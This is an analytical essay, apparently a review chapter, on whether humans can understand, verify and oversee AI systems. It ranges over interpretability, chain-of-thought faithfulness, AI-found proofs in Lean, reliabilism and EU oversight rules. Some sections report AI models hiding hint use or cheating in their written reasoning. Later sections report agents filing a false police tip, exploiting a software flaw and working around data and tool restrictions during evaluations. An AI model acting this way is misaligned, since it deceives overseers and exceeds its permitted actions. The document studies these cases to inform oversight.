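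Researchers still have no agreed way to validate their explanations of how a system works. Barez and colleagues propose judging an explanation on five points: whether it identifies the parts responsible, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it stays the same when the analysis is repeated, whether changing the identified parts has the predicted effect, and whether people can understand it. Repeatability is a problem for sparse autoencoders, because training one again from a different random start can produce different features.

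### Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether researchers can use this text, without special tools, to learn how a model reached its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers traced one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had probably learned that explanation from text written by people, separately from learning to add.

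In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but they hardly ever mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model had used a hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

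Barez and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning may be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A model can use a hint to a multiple-choice question without working anything out, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to catch it cheating on programming tasks. But when they trained a model to avoid writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without saying so.

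More capable models may also be able to solve problems with less written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

If a model's written reasoning includes a plan to cheat, an overseer has good grounds for investigating, but reasoning that mentions no wrongdoing doesn't show that the model did nothing wrong.

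Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. Some models trained this way have accurately disclosed hidden goals that researchers had given them. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes other experiments, in which researchers inject a "thought" directly into a model to test whether it can introspect. Barez and colleagues warn that such reports can change with the wording of the question, and that models tend to confirm whatever the questioner suggests. They recommend treating a report as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the feature the model reported using.

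### Complete explanations or useful tools?

Some researchers, such as Leo Gao, still aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their best argument concerns hidden dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deceiving people, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Researchers examine a share $s$ of the network, would certainly recognise the mechanism, and find nothing. If $p$ is the original probability, the new one is

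$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

After researchers have examined 30% of the network, the probability has fallen only from 10% to 7.2%. They would have to examine 99% to bring it down to about 0.1%. In practice, they don't know what share they have examined, and they could miss a mechanism spread across many parts even if they had looked at each one.

Two leading teams have nevertheless turned to more limited goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the following year. Companies already have to investigate why their models misbehave, and can't wait for a complete theory.

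Methods that explain only part of a system have produced useful results. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers found an internal direction connected with recognising tests. They suppressed it to see how the model behaved when it was less aware of being tested, although they had not explained how that awareness arose. Anthropic also trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, with methods including sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internal values or training data, failed.

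It is less clear how often looking inside a model beats simpler methods. Barez and colleagues say that ordinary written instructions often control a model better than changes to its internal values. They also cite a 2026 test in which tools for reading internal values gave AI agents no clear advantage in investigating other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that their own tool helped agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Both results may be right, since the tools and tests differed, but a comparison by people who invented none of the tools would be more convincing.

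### How far this helps people predict or correct a system

Researchers can use these methods to predict what a specific change will do. Someone who has found the features for Texas can predict that replacing them with those for California will change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This ability is part of what Hills and de Regt mean by understanding. But an operator usually needs to know how the model will respond to an unfamiliar request, and a graph made for one prompt is little help in predicting the response to another.

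The methods can also help correct a model. Researchers can locate the parameters most responsible for a false statement and alter them. Early versions of this technique damaged the model's other abilities much more than newer ones do. An edit may still leave another route to the same behaviour, so researchers have to test the edited model on differently worded questions.

A steering direction that works on the examples researchers used to find it often works less well on related tasks, and operators get no warning when it stops working. They therefore need to keep checking the model's outputs, just as they would without steering.

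Thompson's circuit shows how partial understanding could do more than this. Researchers never found out how it measured time, but they found that every pulse reset the circuit, which ruled out a class of failures. In large language models, researchers have so far found many mechanisms but no comparable fact that limits what the rest of the model can do.

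## Can a proof or a good record replace understanding?

A proof can replace understanding when people only need to know that something is true. A good record can replace it as long as conditions stay similar to those where the system has worked well. Neither explains why a system works, so neither helps much in predicting the effect of a change. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, when mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-color theorem.

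### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They showed that it must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries, and that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest, because a smaller one would need five colours too. So no map needs five colours. The outline is easy to follow, but a computer had to check more than a thousand arrangements.

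The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. As Beisbart explains, Tymoczko called a proof *surveyable* if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. Nobody could check Appel and Haken's whole list that way in a reasonable time, so people who believed the theorem were partly relying on evidence that the computer had worked properly. Tymoczko compared this to a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon first proves many results that the others can follow, then announces results that are too complicated for them, which they accept because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

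Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. In Teller's view, mathematicians want proofs to be surveyable so they can tell whether the steps are valid, but a valid proof is a proof whether or not anyone can survey it. He saw the computer as just a new means of checking. According to Beisbart, Teller held that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the arrangements with the computer's help.

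Teller seems right about what a proof is. Checking by hand isn't especially safe either, since mathematicians accepted an earlier proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. The theorem now also has a *formal proof*, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. A formal proof removes nearly all doubt that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help people who found the thousand cases unilluminating in 1976 understand why four colours are enough.

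### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. About 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

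The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to finish. But people needed only a day to establish that the proof was correct, and nobody had to follow the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they checked: that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

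The checking programs can have faults too, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that AI agents are very good at finding them. The most important part is the kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes additional kernels that people can use to recheck a proof. One comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, in case the software that runs the original has a fault.

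This resembles N-version programming, but it depends less on the versions making independent mistakes. People still have to trust Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about the new kernel, and the proof's assumption that ordinary set theory is consistent.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand, partly because of Lean's record. On the day of the announcement, he noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians had never had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though they had retracted several without one.

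### What exactly did the computer check?

A formal proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when $n$ is greater than 2. A programmer might state this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which sounds right. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it.

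A more common problem is that a proof is correct but proves something other than the intended claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked its main theorem.

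Some mathematical statements are very long. An AI company called Axiom used about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of these definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because experts had already examined its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

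Engineers face the same limitation when they prove that a program meets its specification. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification, but it probably still switched off the engines too early. For many neural networks, nobody can even write a specification. There is no formal definition of a photograph of a man's eye, so nobody can prove that Google's retinal network recognises one.

### Knowing that and knowing why

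People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a quick test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its answers only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form too, so the guarantee now holds. For a 100-digit number, a later version of the test needs at most about 106,000 simple trials. A programmer can rely on the result without knowing anything about the 17 million lines. (Mathematicians have had another test that needs no such assumption since 2002, but it is slower.)

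On Hills's account of understanding, mathematicians who knew why the hypothesis is true could also explain the proof in their own words and say what would happen in altered cases. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who said soon after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The experts have since made some progress and can now describe the proof's overall plan, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* summarises in three sentences. Almost all the difficulty is in one estimate, which limits how far certain sums over primes can rise. The hypothesis then follows from this limit in two steps that mathematicians already understand well.

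Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. As he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the 22 November draft is 265 pages long and works through the simplest case in full. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

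On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems that is only about 76,000 lines long. At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in 211 hours, or about five working weeks. This makes it much closer to surveyable, although few people could judge a line of it in ten seconds. The team also made a "readable edition" that is four times as long, so shortening a proof is evidently a different task from making it easier to understand.

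The length of a formal proof's code is a poor guide to how well people understand the theorem. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but specialists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s.

If people understand a method, they should be able to apply it to new problems. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends this method to prove a similar result for a wider family of functions, and describes the method in a short paragraph. This is good evidence that the proof contains a general idea, but weaker evidence that people have grasped it, since Axiom builds AI systems that prove theorems.

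People understand some of the other AI proofs much better. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis studied formulas called polynomials, with variables that can be only 0 or 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies a fair amount, at least one variable must have a noticeable effect on its own. They showed that, if this is true, an ordinary computer could work out a quantum computer's answer for most inputs without needing vastly more reads of the input. The chance that a quantum computer answers yes after reading its input $T$ times is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. The ordinary computer could therefore find the most influential part of the input, read it, and repeat until the unread parts had little influence on the answer.

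A startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, showing that for a polynomial of degree $d$, some variable has an influence of at least roughly $1/d^6$. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that human experts had gone over the proof and understood it, and that four of them had already written an exposition. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof but believed it because of those experts and a Lean certificate. An expert who has followed the argument, unlike someone who has only the certificate, can look for the step that produces the sixth power and ask whether a better argument would give a smaller one.

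Many of the proofs OpenAI released in October were at the other extreme. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that hardly any human had understood any of these proofs.

### Is an unexplained proof worth less?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share the ideas in them. Traditionally, a proof has let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they could in principle check the proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede's view is close to Tymoczko's, though they put more weight on insight than on checking. They acknowledge that proofs written by people are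 often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

"Empty" is too strong, since everyone who relied on the hypothesis now knows it is true. But mathematicians have to change what they reward. Proving a theorem used to be good evidence that someone understood it, so journals and universities could reward the proof. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving similar credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation" of a result. The mathematician Terence Tao likewise wants less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on what he calls digesting it, which includes finding the right proof to replace the first one.

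An operator has less freedom than a mathematician to wait for an explanation, because machines wear out, receive updates and run under new conditions. A proved theorem doesn't change, so mathematicians can safely rely on it for years before anyone understands why it is true.

### Computational reliabilism

When people can't prove that a system is right, they can ask how often it has been right. Durán and Formanek use the name *computational reliabilism* for their view that people can trust an opaque computation if a reliable process produced it. Durán later applied it to medical AI with Karin Jongsma. According to Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, it offers four grounds for trust:

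- Developers have checked the program by formal methods and on test cases with known answers.
- It still performs well when they vary the conditions.
- It has a history of use, including failures, in keeping with the standards of the field.
- The relevant experts think it deserves trust.

The first ground can be very strong within its limits. Suppose that developers finish a network and then test it on $N$ cases chosen at random from the population it will serve. The probability that its score on the test differs from its true accuracy by $\delta$ or more is at most

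$$2e^{-2N\delta^2}.$$

With 1,000 cases, there is at most a 1.3% chance that the score is off by five percentage points or more. Nobody needs to know how the network works to use this formula. But the developers must not use the test cases to choose the network. If they try 100 networks that guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, the best one will very probably get 60 or more right.

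### London and Krishnan

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies people's moods. They use these drugs because patients who take them do better. When knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, London thinks it matters more to verify that a treatment or a program works than to be able to explain it. He also thinks that insisting on explanations could mean less accurate results for patients.

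Patients have died from treatments based on plausible, easy-to-follow reasoning. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but when a large trial tested two of the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

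In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan asks what people want explanations for. They may want to justify relying on a program, find out whether it discriminates, or resolve a disagreement between a program and an expert. She argues that they can often do these things without an explanation. To find out whether a program treats women unfairly, for instance, investigators can compare its results for men and women and look at the data behind it. The program's inner workings are only one source of evidence, and may not be the best.

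### The patients with asthma

In the 1990s a group of American researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, and one was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

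Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the records, however, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did unusually well. The network had presumably learned this pattern. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the group had decided it was too risky to use and had chosen a simpler, less accurate model.

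Some made-up figures show why the network's record did not make it safe to use. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if they go to intensive care and 15% die if they stay at home. A network that predicts 5% is right about every past year and will score well on any records the developers hold back for testing. If a hospital uses this prediction to keep 1,000 such patients at home, about 150 will die instead of 50. Grote and colleagues call this *performativity*, because using the predictions changes the conditions that made them accurate.

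The first of the four grounds would not have revealed the problem. The second would also have missed it if the developers had varied the conditions by testing at other hospitals that sent patients with asthma to intensive care. The network had no history of use. The experts noticed the problem because they could read a rule and knew enough medicine to see that it was dangerous.

London sensibly replies that regulators should restrict each system to the tasks people have tested it on. The researchers had tested whether the network could predict deaths under existing care, which is a different task from deciding who needs care. A randomised trial could compare patients whose doctors use the program with patients whose doctors don't. Grote and colleagues agree that such trials would be ideal, though they are harder to run for programs than for drugs.

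But a trial would have revealed this fault only through the deaths of patients with asthma, whereas reading the rule revealed it before the hospital changed anyone's care. Reading works only for faults a reader can recognise, as the heart drugs show. Where a mistake could kill someone, it makes sense to look for known dangers first and then run the trial to find the others.

### Who decides that a system is reliable?

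A record is evidence about conditions like those in which people collected it, and somebody has to judge which conditions are alike. Korot and colleagues' network, for example, did worse on diseased eyes than on the hospital's photographs as a whole, so somebody has to decide which success rate applies to a patient with mild disease. Epistemologists call this the *generality problem*, because every result belongs to many groups of cases, each with its own success rate. To choose the right group, people need some idea of what affects the network's performance, which is part of understanding it.

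Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. For example, many early symptoms of COVID-19 became less useful for predicting the disease as the virus mutated. And some systems may behave differently during tests, so a good test record may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

Grote and colleagues suspect that computational reliabilism assumes what it is supposed to provide. Two of its grounds for trusting a system depend on a field having settled standards and experts who know when such trust is justified. But new systems often unsettle those standards. Judges disagree, for instance, about how much weight to give a program's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, so expert consensus can't justify relying on it.

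Philosophers disagree about how reliable a system must be for its results to give people knowledge. In 2023 Vandenburgh argued that accuracy alone isn't enough. The system must also respond to the right features, so that it would still be right if circumstances were somewhat different. The pneumonia network fails this test. Buijsman's account, from the same year, sets a weaker requirement. The system needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar enough to the present case, though that range must be wide enough to rule out luck. This is a more realistic standard for a hospital, but someone still has to decide which circumstances are similar enough.

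Durán replied to some of these worries in a 2025 chapter that extends the view to machine learning. He asks how a program performs and also how people specified, coded, used, maintained and retrained it. Reliability then depends on people who keep working on the program and can notice when something has changed. This is more convincing than relying on a score from a single test, but it no longer entirely avoids the need for understanding, because the people who maintain the program have to understand their field and its data, even if they can't explain the network.

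Doboszewski and Elder (July 2026) are more optimistic. Astronomers who photograph black holes collect data faster than they can analyse it. They published an image in 2025 from observations made in 2021, so a faster method would help. They can't check the image against the black hole directly, but they can compare several independent methods of making it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that if people can establish that an opaque method is reliable even here, they can probably do so in many easier cases. They also argue that where such checks exist, people have little need for methods they can interpret.

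The argument works best where people have a second method and time to use it. Astronomers can wait years for an image, and a wrong one injures nobody. A doctor with a patient in the emergency room may have only one program and a few minutes. If the hospital has compared the program's results with biopsies or later diagnoses, the program's record may be good enough for an ordinary case, but the doctor still has to notice when the case isn't ordinary.

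## What must a human overseer know and be able to do?

An overseer needs to notice when a system is going wrong, know how to prevent the harm, and be able to act in time. She also has to stay attentive and want to do the job properly. She can often do this without knowing how the system works inside, as long as she has some other way to tell whether its output is right. Oversight is hardest when she can't check the output because the system is better at the task than she is.

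### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would do.
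- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

An overseer can lack any one of these conditions while meeting the others. If her stop button is broken, she has no causal power, however well she understands the machine. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may know exactly what to do in an emergency, but she lacks self-control if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A racist in charge of a university's admissions program could meet the first three conditions and use those abilities to reject applicants whom the program had ranked highly.

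Employers can also give well-meaning people the wrong intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also correct any unfairness in the program that ranks them. Her duties conflict if she can only correct unfairness by inviting people who look less suitable. People who must file a report whenever they overrule a system also have a reason not to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a more interesting and satisfying job would make good intentions more likely, though it wouldn't stop someone who meant harm.

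According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If she lacks any of them, it is unfair to blame her when something goes wrong. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone's crash, than those who had one.

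Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because it depends on the job. Part of the answer comes from control theory. An overseer who relies on feedback must be able to act faster than the error grows, and according to Ashby's law of requisite variety, having only a few possible responses limits what she can achieve.

### Meaningful human control

Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, but "meaningful human control" has a separate history in the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. *Tracking* means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* means at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and accepts that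 others may hold her responsible for its effects. Ratti uses the same two names for his conditions on scientists' control of their methods.

A car's airbag shows how the two accounts differ. It inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, so nobody can oversee it in Sterz and colleagues' sense. But it is under meaningful human control, because it responds to the fact that matters, a violent impact, and its engineers understand it and can answer for it. Conversely, a doctor might have the power to overrule the pneumonia network that rated asthma patients as low-risk, but the network still wouldn't satisfy tracking, because it responded to the care past patients had received and not to the danger they were in.

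Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is better for deciding whether to build or use a system, since it covers the designers as well as the operator. Sterz and colleagues' account is more useful for checking whether a particular overseer can do her job. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that a person in the process may lack meaningful control even if the system can't proceed without her approval. She may not understand the system's effects or may trust it too much to question it.

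### What a radiologist needs to know

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, 76% of them for radiology. Suppose a radiologist oversees a program that marks chest X-rays when it detects signs of lung cancer.

| Subject | What she must know | What she may ignore |
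|---|---|---|
| The program | Which kinds of patients its makers tested it on, and how often it was wrong about them | Its parameters and the method that trained it |
| The X-ray | Whether it is clear, complete and of the right patient | How the program turns pixels into a score |
| The result | What a mark means, and how high a score has to be to produce one | Why the score is 0.81 and not 0.79 |
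| The patient | Symptoms, history and earlier X-rays that the program didn't receive | Details that would not change the diagnosis or treatment |
| Updates | Whether she should now rely on the program more or less, and for whom | Which parameters changed |
| Her options | How to overrule the program, which further tests would settle a doubt, and whom to tell about repeated errors | How engineers would correct the fault |

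To interpret a mark, she also needs to know how common the disease is among her patients. Let $s$ be the share of cancers that the program marks, $f$ the share of healthy patients it marks by mistake, and $\pi$ the share of patients who have cancer. The share of marked patients who really have cancer is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a program marks the scans of 90% of patients who have cancer and 10% of patients who don't. If 1% of all patients have cancer, only about 8% of the marks are right. In a specialist clinic where 20% have it, about 69% are right. A radiologist who moves between two such settings without knowing this will badly misjudge how often the marks are right, even if she understands the program's code.

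She can ignore some things only because somebody else is watching them. If she sees ten patients with lung cancer a year, and an update raises the share of cancers the program misses from 10% to 20%, she should expect two misses a year instead of one. But even without the update, she would see two or more misses in about 26% of years, so she can't tell that anything has changed. In a hospital group with 500 such patients a year, the expected number of misses would rise from 50 to 100, which the group could notice if somebody follows up the patients and records the results.

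Wood and Rebera give an example of a mistake that an overseer can catch without understanding the system. A security program flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard who looks at the video sees that there is no weapon. This works because the guard can recognise a weapon. It wouldn't work with Google's retinal network, which predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, because an ophthalmologist can't see the person's sex in the photograph. She would have to check the answer against the patient's records.

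### Acting in time

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" because people are too slow to keep up with fast machines. He compared people to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car.

Wiener thought that people might be able to understand any machine they could build, but only long after it had acted. He argued that our understanding of machines needs to develop as fast as their performance if we are to prevent disasters. And if nobody can interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to be sure beforehand that the purpose we have given it is the one we really want.

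Wood and Rebera's modern example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell far faster than any person can react. A faulty program that places 10,000 orders a second will have placed 2,500 before a person with a quarter-second reaction time can press a button. The people in charge can still set limits in advance. Stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. But somebody must know which limits matter, and that usually takes more understanding than reacting to a fault that has already appeared.

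### Noticing that something is wrong

An overseer may have the power and time to act and still do nothing because she hasn't noticed a problem. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, was working through randomly chosen web pages, inventing example tasks for each and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form claiming that it might have information and had seen someone who matched the description.

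ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The police website marked the model's false tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who hadn't known about it either, called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

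According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic could have stopped the process at any time and shut it down after finding the tip. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had causal power but lacked epistemic access. The incident did little harm mainly because of a spam filter that neither Anthropic nor a detective was operating.

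Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes this and other incidents. Models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the report that in most of the cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

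Problems are hard to notice when there is so much material to review. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. It later realised that the search had missed some transcripts, and in August it found a fourth case among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

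Reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would have taken one person about 77 working years. Anthropic therefore had to rely on one of its models to review what its models had done. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on this method, but it doesn't show how many unknown incidents the search would miss.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

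- understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

This requires overseers to have practical knowledge, similar to what the radiologist needs, but they don't have to be able to explain the network's parameters. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must also give its overseers the training, authority and support they need.

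Sterz and colleagues find all their conditions in Article 14 except fitting intentions, although the Act's penalties give people a motive to comply. They criticise the article for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones. It also mentions the output but not the input, and an overseer who doesn't know that an X-ray is blurred may trust a result that she should reject. Its warning about over-reliance also seems weak to me, because people who know about a bias can still have it.

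These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for eight categories of stand-alone high-risk systems, and that the oversight requirements are unchanged. The date for other high-risk systems is August 2028. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the whole Act will be in effect in 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has mostly just given itself more time.

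### Green's objection and the replies

Legislators may be requiring oversight that people can't provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, while others required that officials be free to depart from a program's advice. Green found that people mostly lack the abilities these policies assume. Research showed that people often accept a program's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right, and that training and explanations don't reliably help.

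Green also argued that such policies do harm, because a government can defend a bad program by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when the program is wrong. He wanted agencies to justify using a program at all and, before they start using it, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this. Like Bainbridge, they find it ironic to ask people to oversee a system meant to avoid their mistakes. But they cite cases in which people did catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues, for example, studied an American child-welfare hotline whose software had sometimes shown staff the wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They also had information about the family from the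 call and from official records, so they didn't have to judge the score by itself.

Another reply is to give people a more suitable task. Sterz and colleagues describe programs that offer a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. If the set has only one answer, the program's decision stands. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and on some tasks this has led to more accurate decisions. But if the person may choose only from the set, she can't correct cases where the right answer is missing, which could be as many as 5%. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling those the developers used to set up the program.

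Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, put more trust in judgement. They argue that an experienced person can recognise a lawful target that nobody should attack, and that no set of rules can capture this ability. If rules could, they say, engineers would probably already have put them into the system. This is not a strong argument about neural networks, which learn to do many things for which nobody can write rules. A commander also can't use it to identify who has good judgement about a particular system.

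Green's demand for evidence fits the four conditions, and a hospital could meet it fairly easily. It might secretly add 200 wrong results to a radiologist's ordinary work in a trial that can't affect patients. If she catches 130 of them, the hospital can be 95% confident that she would catch between about 58% and 72% of similar errors. The hospital would learn more from this than from a record that she completed a training course.

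### An overseer less able than the system

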